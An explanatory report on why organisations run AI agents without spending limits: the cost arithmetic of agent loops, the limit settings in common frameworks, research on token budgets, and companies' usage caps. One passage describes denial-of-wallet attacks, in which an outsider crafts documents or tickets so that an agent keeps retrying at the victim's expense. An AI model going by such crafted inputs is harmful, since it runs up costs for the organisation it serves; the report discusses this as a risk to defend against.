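# Why organisations run AI agents without resource limits, and what the agents consume when they fail

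## What an agent run consumes and where a limit can be set

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a folder or running a test. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again, until something stops the loop. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, search documents and operate cloud systems. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop. Every pass through the loop consumes resources, mainly tokens, the units of text a few characters long by which providers measure and bill the use of a model. Many organisations nonetheless set generous limits on what a run may consume, or none at all. Some have good reasons for this, and some have received surprisingly large bills.

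### The loop and its unknown length

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the loop inside Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which developers can build into their own products with a software kit called the Agent SDK. The model first receives the user's prompt, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. It responds with text, tool requests or both. The kit runs each requested tool, adds the results to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool, and the kit returns that response with the token count and the cost. OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to a similar kit, describes almost the same loop but adds the "handoff", in which one agent passes the work to another and the loop continues.

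Anthropic gives the example of a prompt to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files, and on the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again. They pass, so the fourth turn contains only a closing message. If the edit had been wrong, the run would have continued for a fifth turn and possibly many more. The model's output determines when the run stops, and that output depends on tool results that nobody has seen when the run starts. A question about which files are in a folder takes two or three turns. A request to restructure a login module can take dozens of tool calls, and a request to "improve this codebase" has no natural end.

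In an article on its cost-control system TokenOps, Microsoft describes a test in which its engineers gave a research agent a search tool that returned real web results with the text garbled and the prices masked. The agent could not finish its task, so it kept searching. Microsoft says such a task might loop three times or 30.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe the agent loop as a feedback path in which the output of one pass becomes the input of the next. A tool result, an error or a delegation to another agent can keep the path active. Agents normally work by iterating in this way, and the researchers count a loop as faulty only when it lacks an effective stopping bound, meaning a limit in the program that ends the loop whatever the model outputs. They confirmed such faults in 47 published projects.

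### What a run uses up

Microsoft's formula for the model cost of a run adds up the cost of each call. A call costs its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. The number of calls is the loop's depth (the number of sequential steps) times its breadth (the number of subagents, or helper agents, working in parallel). Most of the cost comes from tokens, but an agent may also call a paid search service or another company's database, each of which charges separately.

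A run also takes time and occupies a worker process that other requests may be waiting for. It counts towards the customer's rate limit, the number of requests or tokens a provider allows per minute, so one busy agent can cause the provider to refuse every request from a colleague's program. Agents that compile code or train models use processors and graphics chips. Logs, copies and downloads fill storage, and moving files creates network traffic, which cloud providers often charge for separately. An agent with permission to start cloud machines can leave them running after it stops, and a limit on the agent's tokens will not shut them down.

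An agent run also uses other people's servers and time. If an agent fetches pages from a website ten thousand times, the site has to serve every one. Hou and colleagues list file writes, database updates and ticket creation among the actions that a loop may repeat. Somebody then has to read the tickets and clean up the database. Human attention is probably the hardest of these resources to account for, since no provider meters it.

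### How tokens add up

The model keeps no memory of its own between calls. In the basic design the program therefore sends the whole history again at every step, and the provider charges for all of it. Let the run begin with a context of S tokens (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) and let every step add d tokens of model output and tool results. Step 1 reads S tokens, step 2 reads S + d, and step k reads S + (k − 1)d. Adding these up over n steps gives

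nS + d·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with its square. With S = 10,000 and d = 2,000, the second term overtakes the first after 11 steps. A run of 50 steps reads 2.95 million tokens. A run of 500 steps reads 254.5 million, so ten times the steps cost about 86 times as much.

Prices differ by model and change often, so this example assumes $5 per million input tokens. At that price, the short run costs $14.75 and the long one $1,272.50. Output tokens add to this, but their number grows only in proportion to n, so rereading accounts for most of the cost of a long run.

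Caching is one of two techniques that change the result. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the same text comes again at the start of a request. Anthropic's kit does this automatically for the parts that stay constant. If a cache covers the entire earlier history and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, each token costs the full price once and a tenth of it on every later reading. The 500-step run then falls to about $132, but part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps, so ten times the steps cost 67 times as much.

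Shortening the history keeps the cost of a run from growing quadratically. When the context nears the model's limit, Anthropic's kit replaces older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. If a program compacts at 200,000 tokens and continues from a summary of 20,000, no step can read more than 200,000 tokens, and after the first compaction the total cost rises roughly linearly with the number of steps.

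| Treatment of the history | 50 steps | 500 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resent in full, full price | $14.75 | $1,272.50 | 86 |
| Resent in full, earlier text at a tenth of the price | $1.96 | $132 | 67 |
| Compacted at 200,000 tokens, full price | $14.75 | $267 | 18 |

OpenAI's kit lets a developer trim the history by hand before each call, and its example keeps only the last five items. The kit can also store the history on OpenAI's servers, so the program doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process it.

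Splitting the work among subagents also reduces the number of tokens read. A subagent returns only its final response, so the main agent's history grows by a summary and not by everything the subagent read. In the example, ten subagents of 50 steps each would read 29.5 million tokens in total, compared with 254.5 million for one agent that took all 500 steps. If the subagents ran in parallel, they would also use tokens faster.

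However, Anthropic warns that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. Compaction also removes the accidental limit set by the context window, so a run can continue for as long as somebody pays for it. Without compaction, the run in the example would hold just over a million tokens by step 500, and on a model with a smaller context window it would have had to stop well before then.

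### Where a limit can sit

The narrowest limit applies to a single step. A program can cap the length of one response, set a timeout on a tool, or store an oversized tool result and pass the model a reference to it. These limits bound d in the formula but not n.

A limit on the run caps its total consumption. It can be set in steps, tokens, dollars or minutes, and the choice matters because a step that reads a large file or reasons at length can consume many times as much as another. Docker's *Budget*, part of the software company's documentation for its agent tool, describes limits on money, tokens and working time that can be set together. The message that ends the run identifies which limit was crossed.

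Runs that involve several agents need one shared count of spending. Microsoft's engineers learned this from a bug in their own test bench, where a research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes under a common budget of $2. Each process kept its own counter starting at zero, so the two agents could have spent $4 together while passing every check. The engineers moved the count into one ledger that both agents read and write.

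Limits can also be set above the run, at the level of the user or team and then the API key, the secret code a program uses to identify itself to a provider. Companies often enforce these limits through a gateway, a server between their programs and the model providers. A gateway handles single requests and groups them by key, user or team. It cannot connect the requests from one run unless they carry a label for that run, so a run that uses two providers and three keys may stay under every limit even though its total use would exceed one. A per-key limit also applies to everyone who shares the key, so one agent can exhaust the allowance and stop the work of the rest.

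The cloud account is the widest scope, and the only one of these that covers the machines, storage and traffic that an agent has started but the model provider does not meter. An organisation can also limit spending over a period of time, such as a month, for a key, a team or an account. A monthly cap of $20,000 still allows a single run to spend the full amount on the first of the month.

A budget cap can stop a runaway agent if it keeps a running estimate of spending and can refuse the next request, as three gateways in Microsoft's comparison do (LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's). Microsoft argues that no budget cap can stop a runaway, because the total is known only after the fact, but this is true only of caps that rely on the provider's billing data, which arrive late.

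Microsoft, which has a product to recommend, has little evidence so far for limits on individual runs. In 27 scored trials, TokenOps lowered the mean cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26. The runs cost only a few cents each, and neither figure measures whether the agent's answer was right.

### Settings and defaults in common frameworks

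Most developers build agents on a framework, and the framework's default limit applies unless they set their own. The limit settings have similar names but count different things.

| Framework | Setting | What it counts | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | max_turns | passes through the loop | 10 |
| LangGraph | recursion_limit | steps of the graph | 25 |
| LangChain's createDeepAgent | recursion limit | steps of the graph | 10,000 |
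| Anthropic Agent SDK | max_turns | turns | no limit |
| Anthropic Agent SDK | max_budget_usd | dollars | no limit |
| Docker's agent tool | max_cost, max_tokens, max_time | dollars, tokens, working time | no limit |

The figure for OpenAI's kit comes from Tessl's copy of the version 0.6.0 reference. A run that exceeds the limit ends with a MaxTurnsExceeded error. LangChain, a widely used framework, has a similar setting called max_iterations, and CrewAI has one called max_iter. LangChain warns developers that disabling max_iterations may cause infinite loops, as Hou and colleagues note.

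LangGraph, from the same company as LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of connected operations and limits how long a run can continue. The default limit is 25, according to LangChain's *recursion_limit*. An operator can change it for a whole deployment with one environment variable, according to a reply in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, another thread on the company's forum, a developer called nirgi reported that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed within a limit of 50. Another user, pawel-twardziak, explained from the source code that the limit counts "supersteps", the ticks of the scheduler that moves work through the graph. Each model call takes one superstep, and so does each round of tool use, however many tools run in parallel, so the run had used about 33 to 35.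 By his arithmetic, a limit of 50 allows a plain agent 25 model calls, but only 12 if the developer has added one operation before and one after each call.

The default of 25 therefore gives a plain agent about 12 model calls, which in the worked example use 252,000 input tokens and cost $1.26. Legitimate work often needs more. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the help page for the error raised at the limit, suggests looking for an endless cycle in the code or, if the graph is simply complex, passing in a higher limit. Its sample value of 1,000 allows about 500 model calls, the number in the $1,272.50 run. One of the company's components does not accept a limit below 25 because, according to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a lower value "would break otherwise-valid runs".

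createDeepAgent, a LangChain function that assembles a ready-made agent, has generous default limits. An answer in *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?* cites the source code for a recursion limit of 10,000 supersteps and automatic summarising at 170,000 tokens. That recursion limit allows at most about 5,000 model calls. If each call reads up to 170,000 tokens, the maximum is about 850 million tokens, or $4,250 at the assumed price. Few tasks will come near that total, presumably by design.

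Even a limit as high as $4,250 lets an organisation work out its worst case per run and decide whether it can afford it. Without a limit, the worst case depends on things nobody chose for the purpose, such as the balance on a prepaid account or when a colleague looks at a dashboard. Anthropic considers an unlimited loop fine for well-scoped tasks and calls a budget "a good default for production agents", but its kit sets no limit by default.

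### Hard limits, alerts and rate limits

A hard limit, or cap, blocks further consumption once the run reaches it. An alert only notifies someone that consumption has passed a threshold. If the alert goes out at two in the morning, the agent can keep running until someone wakes up and stops it. Agent monitoring products do not always offer both. In Microsoft's comparison, Langfuse records the cost of a run but cannot stop it, while the three gateways can.

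A run can exceed even a hard limit. The cost of a response is unknown until it arrives, so Anthropic's kit compares spending with the cap only afterwards. A run can overshoot by the price of one response, plus whatever its subagents spend before they stop. It can also exceed the turn limit. If a user's new message is waiting when the run reaches that limit, the kit starts a new turn for it and restarts the count, although the dollar total keeps accumulating. To address overshoot, TokenOps checks the worst-case cost before each call and shortens or refuses a call that might exceed the remaining budget.

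Rate limits restrict how fast an agent consumes resources but don't cap the total. An agent limited to one million input tokens per minute can still read 1.44 billion tokens in a day, which costs $7,200 at $5 per million.

A hard limit can also do harm, because halting legitimate work causes the kind of outage the limit is meant to prevent. So when a run has used about 80 per cent of its budget, Microsoft's system first switches it to a cheaper model and tells it to answer from the information it already has, and halts it only as a last resort.

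### Overuse, runaway runs and attacks

The same bill can have different causes. One is overuse, which is heavy consumption that people chose or encouraged. An engineer who runs twenty agents overnight on a hard problem is overusing in this sense, but may be getting good value. Some workplaces treat usage itself as an achievement, and people there try to use as many tokens as possible, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Microsoft applies the word more loosely, to the habit of responding to every weak result with more reasoning, retries and subagents.

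A runaway run keeps consuming resources after it has stopped making useful progress, often without anyone knowing. It can be hard to distinguish from overuse, since an agent on its three-hundredth attempt to find a bug may be about to succeed. Repetition is the best available sign of a runaway. TokenOps looks for the same action producing the same result, first inserts a correction into the conversation, and halts the run if the repetition continues. This check would miss an agent that fails in a new way each time.

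A denial-of-wallet attack harms a victim by deliberately making it pay for useless computation. An attacker may flood a service with requests, but attacking an agent is cheaper. Hou and colleagues consider an outsider who can only send the agent ordinary inputs, such as a document, a web address or a support ticket, and who writes them so that the agent keeps retrying. The victim then pays for every retry that the attacker's single request sets off. Because this attack works by causing a runaway run, a stopping bound limits the damage from it as well as from accidental runaway runs.

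Security specialists call these problems "Unbounded Consumption". The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community body known for ranking software risks, which keeps a top ten for applications built on language models. Unbounded consumption ranked tenth in the 2025 edition. In the 2026 edition it ranks sixth, according to both Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

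The rise is weak evidence of how often agents run away by accident, because the category is broader and leans towards hostile use. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* summarises the 2025 text as covering denial of service, denial of wallet, degraded performance and the copying of a model through mass queries. The recommended safeguards include checks on input size, rate limits, quotas and monitoring of resource use. Quotas on outside users do not limit a company's own agent when it loops on an employee's task under the company's own key.

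## What extra budget buys and what a tight cap costs

The economic case for loose limits starts from the value of finished work. More tokens often raise an agent's chance of finishing, the number it needs varies widely, and a run that stops early may produce nothing useful for the money spent. Some managers add that a company recovers from overspending more easily than from falling behind its competitors. The first three claims have good evidence, at least for some kinds of work, while the fourth rests mostly on anecdotes. Even if all four are true, they favour a high limit over a low one and don't justify having no limit.

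### More tokens, more success

Some of the clearest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and does not sell tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), agents attempted hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

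A constant gain per doubling means that each further point takes more tokens than the last. Going from 5 million tokens to 10 million takes 5 million more, and going from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million more for the same gain. Runs on AISI's exercises were still cheap, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, presumably because most of the tokens came from a cache. Fifty million uncached input tokens would cost $500 at the $10 per million that TechRadar's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

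Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests alongside AISI, proposes a more useful measure: cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. The figure is high with a very small budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Both organisations found this pattern on their difficult tasks, so even where more tokens keep helping, each success eventually becomes more expensive.

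The right budget depends heavily on the length of the task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could succeed with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that performance on two long simulated attacks did not plateau as the budget grew. Extra budget matters less and less on shorter exercises. By May 2026, AISI was recording success rates near 100 per cent for the newest models on the longest tasks in its narrow suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

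*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended AISI's work to other subjects. For each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), it estimated the largest budget that evaluators usually allow and measured how much six models gained from a larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Mean gain (points) |
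|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

More tokens do help in software, but most of the benefit comes within the usual budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large produced almost no improvement. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

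These figures probably overstate the benefit of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submitted answers was right, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one, so more tokens could never lower the score. In half the runs, the agent also learned after each submission whether it was correct, feedback that isn't available when a company's agent drafts a contract or answers a customer.

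Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. This figure is often quoted in favour of spending more. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents, which search in parallel. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's own research test. However, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and Anthropic says they make economic sense only for high-value tasks.

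Anthropic sells tokens, so it profits when customers find this persuasive. The 80 per cent figure is also a correlation in data that include different models, so it doesn't show what a larger budget would do for any particular agent. But the company also reports evidence against its own interest. Upgrading to a newer model helped more than doubling the older model's token budget did, and early versions of the system started 50 subagents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. A provider earns as much from those tokens as from useful ones. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, argues that providers are in effect subsidising tokens to attract customers. If so, a budget that pays for itself today may not do so after a price rise.

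Heavy use can also be a sign that an agent is struggling. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had agents built on eight models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. When they ranked each problem's four runs by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved. These findings don't prove that a cap would have been harmless.

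*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports a similar result. DeepSeek V4 had the longest sessions, with a median of 29 minutes, and gained 6 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained 20 points in sessions of about three minutes.

Many agents don't use much of a large allowance. In a control experiment in *AgentGA* (2026), 14 of 16 agents stopped on their own before using 90 per cent of their allowance, and the median agent among them used only 12.5 per cent. Some may have stopped too soon, since 11 of the 14 achieved their best score in the last fifth of their experiments. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that web-search agents did no better with a larger allowance of tool calls alone, but improved with an add-on that kept them informed of their budget. A generous limit therefore adds less consumption on ordinary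 runs than its size suggests, and most of the extra consumption comes from the exceptional runs that use much more of the allowance.

### Predicting the cost of a run

A cap is hard to set because runs vary in cost. Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30 in tokens, although the most expensive of a task's four runs typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. Differences between tasks were larger, with the most expensive task using about 7 million more tokens on average than the cheapest.

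Neither people nor models predicted token use well. Experts estimated how long each task would take a programmer, and 6.7 per cent of the tasks they rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models systematically underestimated their own token use, and the correlation between their predictions and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

A trial run gives a better prediction of cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3 on five software tasks, with varying task descriptions and amounts of reasoning. The costs of repeated runs with identical settings typically differed from their average by a factor of only 1.34. Cutting a full specification down to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7 per cent overall, and by 115 per cent on one task. Without a trial run, predictions for a new task had a median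 error of 161 per cent. One trial costing 11 cents reduced this to 36 per cent, and 1.9 times the resulting prediction covered the average cost in 90 per cent of the other settings.

Individual runs vary around those averages, so a cap on a single run would need to be higher, perhaps three or four times the prediction, which costs 11 cents to make. Smékal tested only five tasks, and the agents solved four of them at least 98 per cent of the time, so the method may do worse on harder and less familiar work. But uncertainty about cost is a reason to set the cap well above the estimate rather than go without one.

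The unit of the cap also matters. In *TurnCost* (2026), the number of turns accounts for 84 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of a coding run's cost, which makes a turn limit a reasonable substitute for a dollar limit. But an agent can reach one limit long before the other. In *CodeClash* (2025), a programming benchmark, agents had 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing. They almost never reached the dollar limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

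### What a stopped run leaves behind

In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) limited agents to 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, after verifying that every task could be solved within those limits. When the agents used GPT-4.1, running out of turns or tokens still accounted for 45 per cent of failures on retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 83 per cent on customer-management tasks, such as working out how long staff took to handle a case.

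The percentages rest on small numbers. The caps ended 5 of 30 retail tasks, where 11 failed in total, and 5 of 30 customer-management tasks, where 6 failed. They also ended two airline tasks but no file-system or medical tasks, so they accounted for 12 of the 53 failures across all five kinds of work, or 23 per cent.

The tasks could be solved within the cap, but the agents took longer routes. In customer management, one tool could return more than 200 cases, and the agent had to copy out the whole list as input for the tool that calculated the average. In retail, agents used four to seven turns just to fetch the customer's profile and orders. Song and colleagues changed the tools so that one response also contained the result the agent would probably request next. With the same caps, three of the five tasks in each group then succeeded. A higher cap might also have let some of them succeed,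 but the agents would still have used extra resources to work with the clumsy tools.

The loss from stopping an agent at a cap also depends on what the program does with unfinished work. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed recorded runs of programming agents and tested the code at each step. With one of the models, stopping each successful run as soon as its code was correct would have saved 39 per cent of the total cost, though that moment could only be identified afterwards. The code was often correct before any of the agent's own tests had passed. A program that submits the code it has at the cap can therefore still deliver a solved task, which would be lost if the program discarded unfinished work.

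Unfinished code may already work, but a half-finished database migration can be worse than none. Saving the program's state at the limit and letting somebody decide whether to continue would help with such jobs. Anthropic built its research system to resume after errors because restarting was expensive, and the same mechanism could let an agent stopped by a cap continue later without losing its work.

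Other rules for ending a run waste less than a cap does. Yang and colleagues found that in runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B where the agent's own tests passed, 42 per cent of the cost came after the first pass in one framework and 66 per cent in another. In new runs of the first framework, a rule that submitted the code once the same version had passed twice saved about 23 per cent. The share of tasks solved fell by one percentage point, though the data could not rule out a fall of more than two points. *EET* (2026) describes a system that uses past experience to end runs early. With GPT-5-mini, it cut the costs of three agents by 19 to 55 per cent, and none of them solved fewer tasks.

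Rules like these use evidence about the work itself, whereas a cap depends only on how much the run has consumed. A cap is therefore a poor way to trim ordinary runs and is most useful for stopping the rare run that would never end.

### A cap worked out in dollars

To see how these effects combine, suppose a finished job is worth $200 and a run that hits the cap yields nothing. Suppose also that 95 per cent of runs finish for $4, 4.9 per cent need $40 to finish, and 0.1 per cent loop forever.

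With a cap of $20, every $40 run stops halfway. The organisation loses a job worth $200 and saves the $20 it had not yet spent, so it is $180 worse off. Averaged over all runs, the cap costs 0.049 × $180, or about $9 per run. It also limits the cost of a loop to $20, but only one run in 1,000 loops, so a loop would have to cost about $9,000 before the $20 cap did better than no cap.

A cap of $100 lets every useful run finish and limits a loop to $100, so loops cost an average of 10 cents per run. This is better than having no cap whenever a loop would cost more than $100, and better than the $20 cap by $8.74 per run. The table gives the averages per run if an unlimited loop costs $10,000. That figure is an assumption, though some loops have cost thousands of dollars.

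| Cap | Value of finished work | Bill | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $199.80 | $15.76 | $184.04 |
| $20 | $190.00 | $4.80 | $185.20 |
| $100 | $199.80 | $5.86 | $193.94 |

The $20 cap does badly because it stops runs that are still very likely to finish. Of every 50 runs that reach $20, 49 will finish if they get another $20. After $40, only loops are left, so the best cap in the example is just above the cost of the most expensive useful run. Real costs don't separate useful runs from loops so cleanly, so a margin up to $100 is sensible.

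Other assumptions move the break-even point. If a stopped run still yields work worth $100, the $20 cap beats no cap once a loop costs about $4,000. If one in every 100 runs loops, the threshold is about $900. If a job is worth only $15 and the organisation knows the run needs $40, it should abandon the run even at the halfway mark, because finishing would cost another $20. The cap should be looser when the work is worth more. Removing a well-placed high cap doesn't help in any of these cases, because it only adds the cost of the loops.

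### Who sets the limit, who gains and who pays

The calculation assumes that the same person benefits from the job, pays for it and sets the limit. In practice, the person who wants the job done often doesn't pay for it, and somebody else may choose the limit. In the example, an employee who receives the finished work gets $199.80 of value per run with either no cap or a $100 cap, and so has no reason to oppose the cap or ask for it.

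A finance department that answers only for the bill would prefer the $20 cap, which saves $1.06 per run compared with the $100 cap. The lower cap also loses $9.80 worth of finished work per run, but that loss appears in another department's results. The model provider earns most when there is no cap, because the bill is its revenue. Customers usually pay for failed runs too, as Bai and colleagues point out. A developer who accepts a framework's default of no limit may never see an invoice.

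*Our AI agent experience* (Mohen and Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, describes an internal announcement from the consulting firm Accenture, obtained by the news site 404 Media. From 1 October 2026, Accenture would pay $29 a month per person centrally for Anthropic's Claude, and projects would have to cover anything above that from their own budgets. Some employees had been spending $500 to $1,000 a month. Fixed-price contracts make up more than 65 per cent of Accenture's bookings, so on much of its work the client benefits from the extra tokens while Accenture pays for them out of its own margin.

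Accenture says it has not put a firm limit on access. Waterschoot (2026) quotes this denial in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* and defends the design, in which everyone gets a basic allowance and any further use is charged to a project code. This lets a project manager see both the cost of the tokens and the value of the work, but somebody has to approve the exceptions. Mohen and Cohen cite a July Accenture paper which says that some parts of the company receive hundreds of requests a day to lift individual limits.

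### The argument against rationing

Mohen and Cohen, who each head a company, think managers should compare the cost of a finished piece of work before and after AI, rather than ask how many tokens to give each employee. Their main example is a website for which an agency had quoted $60,000. Three employees who had never built a website made it with agents in three days, for a few hundred dollars in tokens. In another case, they asked an AI system only to reformat a presentation about a planned acquisition. It also found factual errors and suggested cutting the offer price by 40 per cent. They checked the reasoning and lowered their bid. They argue that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter, but not from falling behind.

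The website was cheap even with nine working days of wages added. But Mohen and Cohen chose examples from their own successes, and they don't say how many projects used as many tokens and failed. The example is also weak evidence against limits in general. An allowance of $29 might well have prevented the website, but Uber's monthly cap of $1,500 per employee, reported by Landymore, would have allowed it.

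Usage figures suggest that giving every employee the same token limit is poorly targeted. By one estimate, a typical office worker who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month. Accenture found that fewer than 10 per cent of users and workflows accounted for the vast majority of the bill in nearly every deployment it examined. A flat limit therefore hardly affects most employees and falls almost entirely on the heaviest users, who may be the most productive people in the company or the most wasteful.

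Whether a company can recover from overspending depends on how much it overspent. In Lichtenberg (2026), *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, the head of the software company Maxio calls the loss "not that much", though annoying for one weekend. A loop that ran for a month might be a more serious loss for a small firm. Mohen and Cohen don't measure how much a company loses by falling behind. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T all cap employees' AI use, so some large companies have evidently decided that they can bear the risk of falling behind. According to Landymore, an Uber executive had said before the company introduced its cap that AI wasn't yielding productivity gains clear enough to match its cost.

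The adviser Mark Neely responded to the same news about Accenture four days before the Fortune argument appeared. Neely (2026), in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance*, also argues that a flat ration underfunds the people who use AI best, but he adds that "uncapped consumption pricing is not a strategy either". He wants companies to measure what each dollar produces, such as proposals drafted, code shipped or hours returned to paid work. This is sensible but slow, and a company that counts proposals may get more of them without getting more value.

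Both sides are arguing about how much each person may spend in a month. Most of the objections to rationing do not apply to a cap on a single run. With the $100 cap from the example, an employee could still start every run that seemed worthwhile, and the company could stop a loop without first knowing the value of each run.

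## Company reports of usage targets, leaderboards and uncapped licences

Executives who explain why they did not limit AI use usually say that they wanted employees to adopt the tools quickly, and seldom start with the value of a finished job. Several large companies measured adoption by counting tokens, and some of their employees responded by tokenmaxxing, or maximising their token use. *What is tokenmaxxing?*, an IBM explainer (Bergmann, 2026), uses the word for the employer's practice of giving employees incentives to maximise their use. These cases are good evidence of overuse and the motives behind it. They seldom involve runaway agents, and among the companies discussed here only Shopify reports having caught any.

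### Uber's budget and its later cap

Uber wanted its engineers to use AI coding tools and ranked teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used them. Use surged after the company rolled out the tools, particularly Claude Code. In *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, The Information reported that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget a few months into the year. The chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told the site that he was "back to the drawing board". Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, specifies that the budget was for coding tools.

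Spending a year's budget in four months is, on average, three times the planned rate. Neppalli Naga described this as a failed forecast, saying that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already". The budget was evidently a plan rather than a hard limit. A monthly cap of one twelfth of the budget would have prevented the overrun, but it would also have stopped engineers from using tools that Uber was urging them to use.

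In May Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that he could not connect the growing use of Claude Code with better features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, although he thought the company might be shipping more. Angelo also quotes the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, as saying that autonomous agents built about 10 per cent of the company's committed code, but neither executive claimed to have measured the value of the tokens used.

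*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, with their commits, the changes they saved to the company's code. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 per cent more commits. Token use also varied widely between weeks with similar numbers of commits, with the 90th percentile 39 to 240 times the 10th.

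So Macdonald's difficulty is probably not unique to Uber. But commits leave out a lot of work. In a company survey, technical staff said in 89 per cent of their evaluations that they had used the agent for something other than coding, such as data analysis or planning. A weak link between tokens and commits therefore doesn't show whether the tokens went to useful work or were wasted.

On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool. The limits are separate, so an engineer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can spend $3,000 a month. A spokesperson said that Uber had introduced the limits "in recent months", so some may have been in force before Macdonald's interview. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis,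 adds that employees can ask for more and Uber decides case by case. It also cites Anthropic's documentation, which puts average spending on Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer per month. Uber's cap is six to ten times that, so it probably affects only the heaviest users.

It is uncertain whether capping use saves much waste. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79 per cent of all tokens. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most 36 per cent of this group's use was unrelated to the week's commits, compared with about half for lighter users. A cap on heavy users would therefore also cut productive use. Accounts of Uber's overrun describe many people using the tools more than the company had planned for, and none mentions an agent stuck in a loop.

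### Meta's "Claudeonomics"

A Meta employee created the company's best-known leaderboard and named it Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 token users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports a total of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, including 281 billion used by the top user. Both this article and The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* report that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Both draw on reporting by The Information, so they count as one source.

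The average is about 700 million tokens per employee. The top user's total is about 400 times that, or roughly 108,000 tokens a second, day and night. Because agents reread their history at every step, five or six running continuously could produce this total if each read 200,000 tokens every ten seconds, or 20,000 a second. In these figures, an agent left on overnight for the leaderboard would look much like one stuck in a loop. The first is overuse even if it produced nothing, because the employee chose to leave it running.

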